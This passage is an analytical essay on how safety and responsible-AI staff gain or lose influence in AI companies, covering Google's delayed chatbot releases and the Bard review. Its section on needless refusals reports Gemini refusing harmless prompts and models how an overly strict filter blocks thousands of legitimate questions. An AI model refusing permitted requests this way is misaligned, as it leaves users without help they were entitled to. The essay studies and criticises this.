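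Kaplan and Mikes (2016), in *Risk Management—the Revealing Hand*, make a more ambitious case for usefulness, based on seven case studies. They argue that good risk management adds value by allowing a firm to take on riskier projects. The same idea might apply to an AI model that gives dangerous answers about chemistry. If safety staff can build a reliable filter, the company can release the model it would otherwise have to hold back, and the product team has good reason to consult them early next time.

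Kaplan and Mikes don't expect risk managers to be agreeable, however. They describe "highly interactive and intrusive dialogues" that bring risks and trade-offs into the open, and they warn that strong biases keep managers from thinking hard about their own risks. A risk manager who wants to be useful in this way must sometimes make her colleagues uncomfortable. If the company judges her by how many projects she makes possible, she will get no credit for recognising one that no safeguard can make acceptable.

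Banks have not settled on one role for their risk staff. In a separate study, *Chief risk officers at crunch time*, Mikes asked whether these officers were "compliance champions" or "business partners". Some risk groups wanted an influential expert voice in important business decisions, while others tried to build risk measures into the formal system for managing performance. Mikes concluded that an approach can suit one bank and fail at another, and that banks should be clearer about what they expect from their risk staff.

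### Does being useful bring authority?

Being useful to product teams helps safety staff get information and access. The people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed needed good relationships with product teams to learn what those teams were planning, since their companies often had no formal rule for sharing the information. Some product teams kept their launch dates secret. In one case, a product team didn't give ethics staff access to a version of the system that matched what customers would use, and the staff had to write their own programs to collect the system's outputs. A reviewer whom the product team considers helpful is more likely to get proper access while the design can still change.

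A record of good advice can also create trust. Suppose a reviewer has found ten real faults in a product and has rarely raised a false alarm. An engineer has good reason to take her eleventh warning seriously, even if he can't check it himself. Her usefulness could then lead to real deference, because he would be relying on her judgement rather than a business case.

But the executive has learned only that she is good at finding faults. He hasn't yet shown that he will make a large sacrifice to follow her advice. As with the forbearance that Aghion and Tirole describe, an executive could follow her advice on ten small fixes and still reject it when she asks him to delay a major launch.

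Ahlawat and colleagues describe an ethics team that wanted a generative AI product to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs because people might misuse them. The product team considered the ability to handle them an exciting selling point and wouldn't reduce it at all. After some argument, the product team kept that feature but accepted the ethics team's more cautious recommendations for other parts of the system. The ethics team could fairly say that it had changed the product, even though it lost the original dispute.

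A team's success rate can be misleading. Suppose a responsible AI team raises 20 objections in a year. Eighteen ask for small fixes, such as a clearer warning or a blocked phrase. The other two ask the company to delay one product by two months and remove a feature from another. If the company accepts every small fix and rejects both expensive requests, the team's success rate is 90%.

| Objection | Cost to the company | Expected harm prevented | Decision |
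|---|---|---|---|
| 18 small fixes | 18 × $5,000 = $90,000 | 18 × $20,000 = $360,000 | Accepted |
| Two-month delay | $4 million | $5 million | Rejected |
| Removal of a feature | $2 million | $3 million | Rejected |

The team has won 18 of its 20 objections, or 90 per cent, and would look influential in an annual report. But those 18 prevented only $360,000 of the $8.36 million in expected harm that all 20 would have prevented, or about 4 per cent. The company spent $90,000 on the team's advice, out of the $6.09 million the team had asked for.

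The team may have had less influence than its 18 successes suggest. If the product managers would have made 12 of the small fixes anyway, the team changed only six decisions. And if the team responds to its two defeats by raising only small objections next year, its success rate will rise to 100 per cent.

The company can be right to reject an expensive objection. If the two-month delay would have prevented only $1 million of harm, it would not have been worth its $4 million cost. The reviewers may have overestimated the danger, or the product team may have underestimated it. To judge the decision, somebody has to estimate the harm as well as count the wins, and for a new kind of AI system that estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

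Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics staff compromised or narrowed their projects in advance because they anticipated how product teams would respond. Most product teams thought about responsible AI only at the very end of development, so one interviewee concentrated on fixes that teams could apply then and spent less time recommending deeper solutions such as new data.

A reviewer who fights over every minor fault will exhaust her colleagues' patience, and they may stop noticing which of her warnings are serious. She should therefore drop some objections and keep those about the most harmful problems. But she may instead keep the ones the product team can accommodate. If she does that for several years, the executives may never hear about the most serious problems and will think they have been following her advice.

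Products that affect few people can also struggle to get support. An engineer wanted to promote better local content for people taking part in civic life, but the product team resisted because changing such a small part of the platform wouldn't advance the team's main goals. Teams that justify their work by the number of users they help will find it hard to justify protecting a small group from severe harm.

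### When helpful staff stop objecting

A reviewing team is captured when it comes to share the aims of those it reviews and stops raising unwelcome objections. Unlike a reviewer who rations her objections and knows what she has left out, a captured reviewer doesn't feel that she is holding anything back, because the product team's goals now seem right to her.

Aghion and Tirole's model helps explain why usefulness and capture are easily confused. In the model, a boss gains more from a subordinate's proposals when their aims agree. A reviewer can bring her aims and an executive's closer together by showing him that safety serves the company's interests, or by giving up whatever aims he dislikes. Either way, he will find her more pleasant to work with and may give her more access and a larger budget.

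The evidence that this happens to AI safety staff is indirect. Ahlawat and colleagues base their warning about capture mainly on studies of privacy and employment law. When lawmakers required companies to prevent discrimination without saying exactly how, companies created offices and procedures. Courts then began to treat the existence of those procedures as evidence of compliance. The legal scholar Ari Waldman found a similar pattern in privacy, where companies produced documents and reviews that did little to protect people's data. He argues that employers constrained privacy staff so much that the staff's work ended up serving corporate surveillance.

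Some of the AI interviews are consistent with capture. Many participants saw their role as providing information and thought they lacked the background to make the final decision. One was frustrated when product teams compromised on ethics to move faster, but still thought product managers should decide. Others wholeheartedly equated AI ethics with accuracy or with giving every user a consistent experience.

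None of this proves they had lost their independence. A product manager has to consider costs and benefits that a reviewer may not see, and a more accurate product is often a fairer one. A better test of independence would be whether a team still objects when ethics and product quality conflict. At one social media company, leaders wanted to cut civic and political content across the board to make the platform more entertaining. An integrity team warned them that some of that content was valuable to society. Its members could work closely with the business and still distinguish what entertained users from what was good for them.

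Discussing safety in terms of product quality can hide such conflicts. One of Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees described companies blocking or changing outputs that contain certain words for people's identities. This makes an embarrassing answer less likely, so it looks like an improvement in quality. It can also prevent the product from producing any output about the groups those words describe. A reviewer who has promised to talk only about improving products will find it harder to explain the harm this does.

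Companies can also value ethics staff mainly for publicity. Deng and colleagues cite several studies that warn against relying too much on profit as a reason for responsible AI. In some of them, companies adopted fairness tools largely for public relations without addressing the underlying harms, or followed ethical practices only when these suited the business. A company that wants an ethics team for its reputation needs the team to exist and publish reports, but doesn't need it to change any decisions.

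This is a form of decoupling, a gap between a company's stated policy and what its staff do day to day. Ali and colleagues point out that the gap can also open later, when a company carries out every review its policy requires but releases the same product it would have released without them. An outsider who checks whether the reviews took place would find nothing wrong.

Ahlawat and colleagues suggest a better check. If a company's testing system measures bias, the company can count how often it approves product updates that exceed the acceptable limit. A safety team could similarly record its objections, with a rough estimate of what each would cost and the harm it would prevent. It would also need to record the objections it decided not to raise, since a useful and well-liked team is most likely to forget those.

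## When does caution cost nothing to those who choose it?

An executive can accept a safety objection and hold a product back without much thought if he loses nothing by it. The company then appears to listen to its safety staff, but outsiders can tell whether it really does only once holding back means losing something.

Caution that requires no sacrifice often takes the form of a conservative default, a cautious course that applies unless someone makes the case against it. A company may lose nothing by following the default because it has no rivals. A reviewer may lose nothing because people blame her for harm but not for delay. Or the company's tools may apply the safe option automatically, so no employee has to give anything up.

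### A model of who holds back

In the earlier example of a release that might do $1 billion of harm, waiting was the right choice because the expected harm was greater than the cost of delay. The same rule works for any release. If going ahead has a probability *p* of causing harm of size *H*, and waiting would remove the danger at a cost of *D*, holding back pays when

*pH* > *D*, or equivalently *p* > *D*/*H*.

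If *D* is $2 million and *H* is $100 million, the company should hold back when the chance of harm is above 2 per cent.

The people who argue about the release each bear only part of these costs. Someone who bears a share *a* of the delay cost and a share *b* of the harm compares *b·pH* with *a·D*, and holds back when

*p* > *aD*/(*bH*).

A reviewer has no sales target, so she might bear only a tenth of the cost of delay (*a* = 0.1). If the product hurt people, everyone would ask why she had approved it, so she gives the harm its full weight (*b* = 1). She therefore wants to hold back at any risk above 0.2 per cent. A product lead who is judged on the launch date bears the full cost of delay (*a* = 1). He may have moved to another job by the time any harm appears, so he gives it only a fifth of its weight (*b* = 0.2). He wants to hold back only if the risk is above 10 per cent.

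If she and the product lead both put the risk at 5 per cent, she will object and he will want to launch, although they agree on every fact. More testing won't settle the argument unless it moves their estimate below 0.2 per cent or above 10 per cent. He can defer to her only between those figures, because below 0.2 per cent she doesn't object and above 10 per cent he would have waited anyway.

The thresholds move with the cost of delay:

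| Who decides | *D* = $0.2m (no serious rival) | *D* = $2m | *D* = $20m (a rival has launched) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who counts all the costs | 0.2% | 2% | 20% |
| Reviewer | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% |
| Product lead | 1% | 10% | 100% |

Across the table, the same 5 per cent risk leads to different choices. With no serious rival, everyone wants to hold back, and an outsider would see a product lead who follows his reviewer's advice. At $2 million, the product lead wants to launch, and at $20 million he would launch even if he were almost certain of harm. His respect for the reviewer may be the same in all three cases.

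The table also shows that a company can be right to take more risk after a rival launches. At $20 million, someone who counted all the costs would release a product with a 5 per cent risk too. But this depends on whose costs go into *D*. A rival's launch makes delay more expensive for the company, which may lose customers for good, but customers lose less from the delay because they can use the rival's product while they wait. Someone deciding on behalf of the public might therefore raise *D* only a little, or even lower it.

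The model leaves out a good deal and assumes that a delay removes the danger completely. If a delay removes only half the danger, the company gains half as much by waiting, and the threshold doubles from 2 to 4 per cent. For a new kind of AI system, *p* and *H* are also guesses.

### Defaults in the tools

Suppose a company's release software shows every new chatbot feature to only 1 per cent of users for the first week. An engineer can skip this step by filling in a form and explaining why. Most engineers probably won't bother, so the company gets a week of cautious testing without anyone having to argue for it. The other 99 per cent of users still wait a week for the feature, but nobody has to decide to delay it.

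Google had few defaults of this kind in early 2023, according to Insurance Journal's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary. The exceptions included research papers, Google Cloud's products and customer deals, and AI research on delicate subjects such as biometrics or children. Outside these areas, a product team that did nothing could end up with no review.

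A cautious default reduces the need for engineers to defer to safety staff. An engineer who leaves the 1 per cent limit in place hasn't taken anyone's advice, and may not know that safety staff chose the figure. The default lasts only as long as the company wants to keep it, because whoever controls the software can change the limit in an afternoon.

### Google before ChatGPT

Google offers a good test of cheap caution because a rival's launch raised its cost of delay within weeks.

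Google engineer Daniel De Freitas began building a chatbot as a side project, and in 2020 Google described it in a research paper under the name Meena. His team wanted to release it, if only in a limited form. Google's leaders refused because it did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness, a former product manager said in Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. De Freitas and another researcher, Noam Shazeer, continued developing the chatbot under a new name, LaMDA, and executives refused their request for a public demonstration. In August 2022 Google let people try LaMDA in an app, but only through structured scenarios, according to Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots*.

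Google's executives had commercial reasons to be careful. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew a chatbot called Tay after users goaded it into supporting Hitler. People familiar with Google's thinking told Fox Business that executives feared similar damage to the company's reputation and to search advertising, which brought in most of its parent company's nearly $283 billion in revenue in 2022.

They said much the same to their own staff. In December 2022, shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT, employees at a Google company meeting asked whether Google had missed an opportunity. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, replied that Google faced more "reputational risk" than a small start-up and was moving more conservatively, according to a CNBC report that Newsio (2022) reposted. Google still had at least 90 per cent of the search market, according to industry estimates.

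In the model's terms, *H* was large because Google risked damaging a trusted product, and *D* had looked small for years because nobody was taking its users. An executive in that position could side with safety staff without particularly respecting their judgement.

Google's treatment of its own ethics researchers while it was holding back its chatbots suggests that its leaders did not always have such regard. *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a New York Times report reprinted by Communications Today, says that Google blocked Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell from publishing a paper on the dangers of large language models, the technology behind such chatbots. This was in late 2020, the year Google presented Meena. Both women had left Google by the end of February 2021. Gebru said that Google had fired her. Google denied this and said that the research was not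 rigorous enough. It accused Mitchell of breaking its code of conduct.

The delay at Google was hardest on the people who had built LaMDA, and they had no power to end it. Two of them, De Freitas and Shazeer, left in late 2021 to found their own chatbot company, although Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had personally asked them to stay.

### The code red

ChatGPT changed how Google weighed the risks of delay. The New York Times, quoted in Slashdot's *Google Calls In Help From Larry Page and Sergey Brin*, suggested that ChatGPT might be the most serious challenger in decades to Google's $149 billion search business. O'Brien (2023), in *Google’s scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle*, quoted an analyst who thought ChatGPT was too inaccurate and too expensive to run to put that business at serious risk. But executives act on the losses they expect from delay, and Google's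 leaders evidently expected large ones.

Employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders declared a "code red" in December and accepted more risk. Kent Walker, the company's top lawyer, told research and safety executives at a meeting that chief executive Sundar Pichai was pushing hard for releases. Jen Gennai directed the Responsible Innovation group, which reviewed products against Google's AI principles. In a recording that The New York Times heard, she summed up Walker's message to her own staff as "What are your concerns? Let's get in line." The newspaper also reported on an internal presentation that described a "Green Lane" for faster approvals. Product teams would carry out some reviews themselves, and Google would "recalibrate" how much risk it was willing to take.

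These measures changed more than *D*. A reviewer whose superiors have told her to help with releases bears a larger share of the cost of delay, so her threshold rises too. According to Insurance Journal, leaders also thought the public might forgive a product's faults if Google called it an experiment. That belief amounts to a lower *H*. In the example above, if *D* rises from $2 million to $20 million and *H* falls by half, the company's threshold rises from 2 to 40 per cent.

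Google relaxed some standards but not others. It scored products' readiness in several categories, and Gennai told her group in December that engineers still had to reach 100 per cent on child safety. On fairness, 80 or 85 per cent might now be enough for a launch, instead of 99. These scores aren't probabilities, so we can't put them into the model, but the pattern fits it, since a child-safety scandal would do Google far more damage than a biased answer from a product it had labelled an experiment.

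### The review of Bard

Google announced its chatbot, Bard, in February 2023. It was based partly on technology that De Freitas and Shazeer had worked on. Employees who tested Bard before its release found serious faults. One reported that its advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash. Another wrote "please do not launch" in an internal message that nearly 7,000 people viewed.

In March, two reviewers in Gennai's group submitted a risk evaluation that recommended blocking Bard's release. Two people familiar with the process told The New York Times that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks. Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March.

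Gennai disputes much of this. She told the newspaper that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks to the document. She also said that reviewers were not supposed to advise on whether to proceed, because Bard was an experiment. She said in Business Insider's *Two Google employees tried to stop the company from launching Bard* (2023) that she had passed the resulting analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, and that they had approved a limited launch. Google told the same outlet that it had released Bard "with significant caution and limits". Some Google employees told Bloomberg that Bard had gone through enough checks and was safer than competing chatbots.

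Fox Business' *Former Google employee* gave a harsher version, in which an anonymous source said that colleagues had wanted to examine Bard's data more closely and that Google had refused because it was losing to ChatGPT. Google said this picture was inaccurate and based on one former employee's view. The source's account supports the earlier reports only weakly, since readers can't check who the source was or what that person had seen.

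If the people who spoke to The New York Times are right, this was an odd override, because the head of the safety group set aside her own reviewers' recommendation and the leaders who approved the launch may never have read it. If Gennai is right, those leaders received a fuller list of risks than the reviewers had written, and the reviewers had gone beyond their role. Even by her account, though, calling Bard an experiment also had an effect inside the company, because it took away the reviewers' right to recommend against the launch.

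### Did the rival cause the change?

Pichai has since explained why Google waited. In April 2026 he said that the internal version of LaMDA had been "a lot more toxic" and that Google had "a higher bar" for quality, as quoted in PPC Land's *Sundar Pichai's candid take on AI search latency and Google's $180bn bet*. He also said that LaMDA had not had enough training from human feedback, in which developers use people's ratings of a model's answers to improve it, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026).

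Google's co-founder Sergey Brin gave a less flattering explanation in *Google Origins and AI Futures* (Brin, 2025), saying the company had been "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things". He added that Google had not taken the underlying technology seriously enough and had invested too little in it.

Pichai and Brin may both be right. Pichai says Google waited because the expected harm was high, and Brin's account adds that the company saw little to lose by waiting. Brin's account deserves somewhat more weight because it is an admission. But both men were looking back several years, and both have a stake in how people remember the episode.

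Google lowered its standard for fairness instead of waiting for a chatbot that met it, so a fixed standard of quality can't have been its only reason for holding back. In early 2023 it also said it wanted testers to have Bard, even if it wasn't perfect, because there was so much excitement about the technology.

Google said that LaMDA had also become safer and more accurate over the years, and a limited launch with disclaimers is less dangerous than an unrestricted one. By March 2023 many people had learned from ChatGPT that chatbots make things up, so an error by Bard may have been less embarrassing. But these changes were more gradual than the code red. ChatGPT's launch probably explains most of the timing, and Google probably kept up much of its earlier caution only while it had little to lose by waiting. Caution under competition is better evidence of deference, so OpenAI's delays in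 2026 deserve separate attention.

### Blame and drug approval

Drug regulators face a similar choice, which researchers have quantified. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can err by approving a drug that doesn't work (a Type I error) or by rejecting one that does (a Type II error).

FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an opinion article, argues that the FDA suffers more for approving a bad drug than for failing to approve a good one. Newspapers can find some of the bad drug's victims and write about how they died, but nobody can identify the patients who would have lived if the agency had approved a good drug. The article describes those patients as lying in an "invisible graveyard". If this is right, the regulator resembles the reviewer in the model, who bears a large share of the harm and a small share of the loss from delay.

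Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated how strict the drug approval standard should be. A standard clinical trial allows a 2.5 per cent chance that an ineffective drug will pass. Lowering that limit keeps out more ineffective drugs but, in a trial of the same size, also rejects more effective ones. They used data on the burden of disease in the United States to estimate the harm from each kind of mistake, then looked for the limit that would minimise the total expected harm.

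*Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), an earlier version of the work, explains the method. "Cost" means mainly harm to patients' health, including both patients who receive an ineffective treatment during the trial and those the decision affects afterwards. The calculation assumes, as a worst case, that an ineffective drug also has harmful side effects. It then sets the number of patients and the pass mark together, so a disease that affects more people calls for a larger trial.

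The best limit depended heavily on the disease. For pancreatic cancer, Isakov and colleagues estimated it at 23.9 to 27.8 per cent, about ten times the usual 2.5 per cent. Patients who are likely to die soon and have no good treatment lose little by trying a drug that fails, but could lose a great deal if the regulator rejects one that works. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, the best limit was 1.2 to 1.5 per cent, so the usual standard was too lenient.

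The prostate result fits poorly with the theory that blame explains everything. An agency that was just afraid of approving bad drugs should be too strict about every disease. A single standard for very different diseases would be too strict for some and too lenient for others, and Montazerhodjat and Lo point out that the usual figures came to medicine from other industries, particularly manufacturing. The calculation weighs harm to patients and does not measure how much blame officials expect, so it shows that the standard is too cautious for some dying patients, but not that fear of bad publicity is the reason.

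Some of the caution that people attribute to fear may come from habit. *Reinterpretation of the results of randomized clinical trials* notes that many scientists accept a 5 per cent risk of finding an effect that isn't there and a 20 per cent risk of missing a real one. In effect, they treat a missed benefit as a quarter as serious as a false discovery. A researcher who uses the customary settings adopts this preference without having to think about it, much as an engineer accepts a default in the company's release software.

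The comparison with AI companies has another weakness. The FDA has no competitor that can approve drugs before it does, and it doesn't lose revenue while it waits. Safety staff at a company can harm their own careers by slowing things down. One former Google employee told Bloomberg that managers had discouraged work on fairness so much that it affected the employee's performance review. For someone in that position, *a* may be well above 0.1, and she may object too rarely.

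### Is a delay easier to undo?

Safety staff can reply that they are right to give delay less weight, because a company that waits too long can still launch next month. It can't take back the knowledge if a model it released helps someone make a biological weapon.

Suppose the company can withdraw a harmful product after only a fraction *r* of the harm has happened. The expected harm from releasing it is then *p·r·H*, and holding back is worthwhile when *p* > *D*/(*rH*). With *D* at $2 million and *H* at $100 million, the threshold is 2 per cent if the harm is irreversible (*r* = 1) and 20 per cent if the company can stop nine-tenths of it (*r* = 0.1). A company should therefore be much more careful about a model that anyone can download and keep than about a chatbot it can switch off, as Microsoft did with Tay.

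Some executives think lost time can't be recovered. In early 2023 Sam Schillace, a technology executive at Microsoft, told colleagues in an email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry about "things that can be fixed later". He believed the first company to introduce a product wins in the long run, sometimes because of a lead of only a few weeks.

Google's history suggests that he overstated the danger of coming second. Bard was late and poorly received, but Google's later Gemini models were among the leading models, and by 2026 Pichai was comparing the company's late start with earlier successes such as YouTube. But Google had unusual advantages. Brin credited its years of research, its own chips and its enormous data centres, and a start-up without these might never have caught up after losing a year.

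Fewer harms can be "fixed later" than it seems, too. A company can correct a chatbot's advice about scuba diving in the next version, but that won't help a diver who has already followed it. Delay is not always reversible either for the people who are waiting. A patient with pancreatic cancer may not live to benefit from a drug that the regulator approves next year. The asymmetry between harm and delay is real for catastrophes, but safety staff have to show that it applies to the product they are reviewing.

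### Needless refusals

Caution can also do harm after a release. Developers train AI models to refuse dangerous requests and often add filters to block them. If these safeguards are too strict, they will also block harmless requests. Someone who asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix might get no answer and then mix them.

Google ran into this problem with Gemini, the successor to Bard. It had switched off Gemini's image generator after a public backlash, and in February 2024 Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, explained what had gone wrong. In a post that Fox Business quoted, he wrote that attempts to make the generator show a range of people had affected images where a range clearly didn't belong. He added that the model had become "way more cautious than we intended" and refused some harmless prompts.

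That backlash made the problem hard to miss. Most needless refusals are much less visible, because each one only wastes a few minutes of one user's time or deprives them of a useful answer. The people who choose a strict filter may never hear about these refusals, but they are sure to hear about a dangerous answer that reaches the newspapers. Competition can weaken worthwhile caution, but it can also remove useless caution, since users who are tired of refusals can switch to another chatbot and the company will notice the lost revenue.

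A hypothetical example shows how large the hidden cost can be. Suppose a chatbot receives a million questions about chemistry, of which 100 are dangerous. A filter blocks 90 of the dangerous questions and mistakenly blocks 1 per cent of the harmless ones. That makes 9,999 needless refusals, or about 111 for every dangerous question blocked. If each dangerous answer would do $10,000 of expected harm and each needless refusal costs a user $5, the filter is still well worth having, because it prevents $900,000 of expected harm at a cost of about $50,000.

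Now suppose safety staff tighten the filter until it blocks 95 of the dangerous questions and 5 per cent of the harmless ones. The five extra blocks prevent another $50,000 of harm, but the tighter filter also refuses 39,996 more harmless questions, which costs users about $200,000, so the change does more harm than good. If the safety team reports only how many dangerous questions it has blocked, executives will see the number rise from 90 to 95 and conclude that the product has improved.

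## Why do engineers follow, ignore or join safety staff?

An executive who agrees with a safety reviewer still needs engineers to act. Engineers usually notice a fault first, because they work on the system every day. They also fill in the review forms and build the fixes. An executive can order them to do this, but can't easily tell whether they have done it well.

Suppose an engineer on the pharmacy chatbot notices in January that it sometimes quotes adult doses for children. If he tells the reviewer that week, the team has time to collect better training data before the launch on 1 March. If he waits until late February, the team can only delay the launch or rush out a patch. He might also write "dose answers tested" on the review form after trying ten easy questions, and the reviewer would have little reason to doubt him. If he thinks her proposed fix is pointless, he may put it off for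 months.

Losses at each of these steps multiply. If engineers report 70 per cent of serious problems in time, describe 80 per cent of those accurately and finish 75 per cent of the resulting fixes, the company fixes 42 per cent of serious problems (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75), even if its executives accept every recommendation.

### Why engineers disengage

In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied technical staff who had no particular interest in responsible AI ("RAI"). Between April and November 2023, they sat in on about 22 hours of meetings and working sessions at one technology organisation and interviewed five of its staff.

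The organisation's governance team wrote templates, ran training and coached data scientists individually, but had little effect. One data scientist filled in the part of a design template that helped her trace her data sources, and skipped the sections on fairness and validation. A developer said she would use the assessment templates only if she had to. One team completed them only afterwards, to show clients that it had complied. Responsible AI came up once, in passing, in the project meetings that the governance team attended.

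Many of these people saw the work as abstract paperwork that mattered less than client deadlines, and some thought it had nothing to do with them. One data scientist, when asked about possible concerns, immediately answered, "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project". Nahar and colleagues suspect that news coverage encourages this reaction because so much of it is about race and gender. An engineer whose system involves neither may conclude that there is nothing to check and miss a risk to privacy or physical safety.

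The researchers observed only meetings at one organisation, so they may have missed more thoughtful conversations elsewhere. A newer study suggests that many engineers see the risks. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) describes interviews with engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research. The engineers could easily name problems such as unfair automated decisions and described safeguards they wanted to add. But they lacked the authority to add them, and their employers rewarded speed over rigour. Lead researcher Alessia Vlasceanu said that raising concerns in such organisations "costs you professionally".

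The Manchester researchers call the result "compliance theatre", a form of decoupling in which an organisation signals its commitment to ethics without consistently acting on it. They plan a larger survey, which should give a better idea of how common it is.

Engineers may hand in an empty form because they see no risk or because they are afraid to mention one. A convincing warning might be enough for those who see no risk, but those who are afraid already believe the warning and need time to act on it or protection from an annoyed manager.

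Even strong ethical commitment doesn't guarantee that a concern will affect the product. In *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people who worked on AI systems for fighting human trafficking. Many were committed to ethics, yet they narrowed, postponed or never acted on some of their concerns. This is partly because an ethical choice can look like a technical one. For example, a developer might treat certain features of escort advertisements as signs of trafficking, although they also appear in advertisements for consensual sex work. This choice could send the police to the wrong people, but the developer may see it as an ordinary decision about data and so not think to ask a safety reviewer.

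### Somebody else's job

Engineers can also accept that a problem is real but think another team should fix it. *Accessibility People, You Go Work on That Thing of Yours over There* (Moharana, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) gives many examples from interviews with 25 practitioners at one large technology company about AI products and disabled people.

The company had separate guidelines for accessibility and responsible AI. The accessibility guidelines mostly covered conventional features such as captions, while the responsible AI reviews focused on race and gender. It was often unclear which process should handle an AI model that produced insulting pictures of disabled people.

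A manager on a software product recalled arguing with a hardware team over who would fix an accessibility problem. "It was like a hot potato," she said. A research manager complained that every project came back to who would pay for the studies, data and staff. Generative AI makes it harder to decide who is responsible, because one team may train a model, a second may build an application on it, and outside customers may use the application. An engineer at any of these stages can sincerely believe that someone else should fix the problem.

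Engineers who found the cause of a problem didn't always fix it. One research engineer traced an early model's tendency to show too many people with cerebral palsy and too many people in wheelchairs to specific training data, but changing the data's influence was complicated and he never tried.

The manager who had described the hot potato eventually took on the job herself. For about six months she added accessibility to her team's requirements, found people to run tests and kept reminding her colleagues, until the company created a formal role. She thought people were "just tired of me banging on about accessibility". Her persistence worked, but the product's disabled users had depended on her volunteering for work outside her job. They wouldn't have needed her to volunteer if an executive had made someone responsible for accessibility at the start.

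All six researchers worked for the company they were studying, and the interviewees were volunteers. One had signed up because she wanted to make it "super clear that we need to do better". The interviewees therefore probably cared more about disability than a random sample would have, which makes the number of unsolved problems more worrying.

### Can a story change an engineer's mind?

Nahar and colleagues tried to reach uninterested engineers with stories about harm that the engineers' own systems might cause. Their tool uses a language model to turn a description of an engineer's project into "sticky stories", which are meant to be concrete, severe, surprising, varied and relevant. In one example, a maintenance system keeps postponing repairs to a building's accessible lift because hardly anyone uses it. The lift eventually breaks down and traps a disabled employee for hours.

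The study tested the stories on 29 practitioners, most of whom were not already advocates of responsible AI. Each participant completed two parts of Microsoft's impact assessment template for a project of their own. Everyone did the first part without stories. For the second, one group read ordinary AI-written stories about harm and the other read sticky stories.

| Group | Average time on first part | Average time on second part | New categories of harm found in second part |
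|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stories | 7.5 minutes | 8.3 minutes | 0.31 |
| Sticky stories | 5.4 minutes | 16.6 minutes | 1.38 |

The part without stories always came first, so practice or tiredness may have affected the second part. But both groups did the parts in the same order, so the order can't easily explain the large difference between them.

It is harder to say whether the stories made any product safer. The participants filled in a form while a researcher watched, which may have made them more diligent than usual. Two months later the researchers sent a follow-up survey to 25 of them, and nine replied. The six who had read sticky stories described changes such as recruiting more diverse people for data collection or checking labels more strictly. The other three reported little or no change. People who had made changes were probably more willing to reply.

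One participant first said that responsible AI had nothing to do with tools that write code. This person called a sticky story "hypothetically possible, but very implausible", then agreed that a coding tool could be biased against code written in languages other than English. The participant was persuaded and did not simply defer. A reviewer might prefer persuasion, since an engineer who has learned to look for harm can find problems that she would miss. But persuasion won't help her with a danger that engineers can't check for themselves.

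Frightening stories could also damage a reviewer's credibility, because an engineer who receives one about every minor feature will soon stop reading them. In a separate evaluation, the sticky stories scored 89 per cent for relevance, against 98 per cent for ordinary ones, because some were too dramatic.

### What earns engineers' respect?

These studies did not measure respect directly, but the interviews suggest that technical competence is one thing that makes engineers willing to listen. An engineering manager in Moharana and colleagues' study, whose team was building a communication tool for disabled people, wanted a machine-learning expert who would be "opinionated" and correct the team's mistakes. Engineers who ask for that much criticism are unlikely to object to a reviewer just because she disagrees with them, and more likely to object if she can't explain how her test works.

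Specific evidence helps too. One participant in the story experiment dismissed the ordinary examples as "very general". A reviewer who can show that the pharmacy chatbot gave an adult dose in answer to 14 out of 200 questions about children will probably persuade engineers more easily than one who says parents are worried.

However, this preference for numbers can push other evidence aside. Widder (2024), in *Epistemic Power, Objectivity and Gender in AI Ethics Labor*, argues that quantified methods make AI ethics seem more legitimate and people's lived experience less so. Some problems also go unmeasured. A data scientist at Moharana and colleagues' company found that some speech recordings were unintelligible. A colleague thought they probably came from people with speech disabilities, but nobody had a plan for handling them, so the data scientist left them out. That left less evidence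 in the data for anyone who later wanted to show that the product failed these users.

Engineers are also more likely to act when the reviewer brings a workable fix. A participant who had been openly dismissive of responsible AI read a sticky story and realised that a simple text filter could remove harmful comments from the training data. The participant said the filter would be "pretty painless to deploy", which was a reason to do it. The research engineer who had traced the wheelchair problem had no easy fix.

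Safety staff can lose engineers' respect by giving inconsistent rulings. A safety analyst told Moharana and colleagues that there was no clear line for which accessibility problems to flag, and that she asked herself, "does this look extra bad to me?" Another analyst faced two conflicting rules. The company's filter blocked sexual content even in a tool that described images to blind people, although sighted users could see the same images. The analyst thought the team should go against the responsible AI policy.

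If an engineer's feature fails review while a colleague's similar feature passes, the engineer may decide that the result depends on the reviewer, and could then look for a lenient one. A searchable list of past rulings, with the reasons for each, would make this harder, although new kinds of AI system will always raise some questions that no earlier ruling covers.

### Engineers with concerns of their own

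Sometimes engineers object before any reviewer does. In 2022, Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 software engineers about ethical concerns they had had at work and interviewed 21 of them (*It's about power*, 2023). The most common concerns were military uses, privacy, advertising and surveillance. The engineers chose to take part, so the study can't show how many others had similar concerns.

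Whether engineers raised a concern, and how others responded, depended largely on how much it threatened the business. One engineer found an error in software that simulated construction cranes. There had been several high-profile crane accidents, and colleagues welcomed the warning, investigated and found a data entry mistake. Another engineer suggested making a virtual reality product usable with one hand, as a competitor had done, and was told that "nobody asked for it". An engineer at a payday lender saw no point in objecting, because he objected to the business itself. He expected the founders to answer, "Alright, leave, I guess."

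Money, immigration status, workplace culture and the company's incentives limited what people could do. An engineer whose right to stay in a country depends on his job risks much more by annoying his manager.

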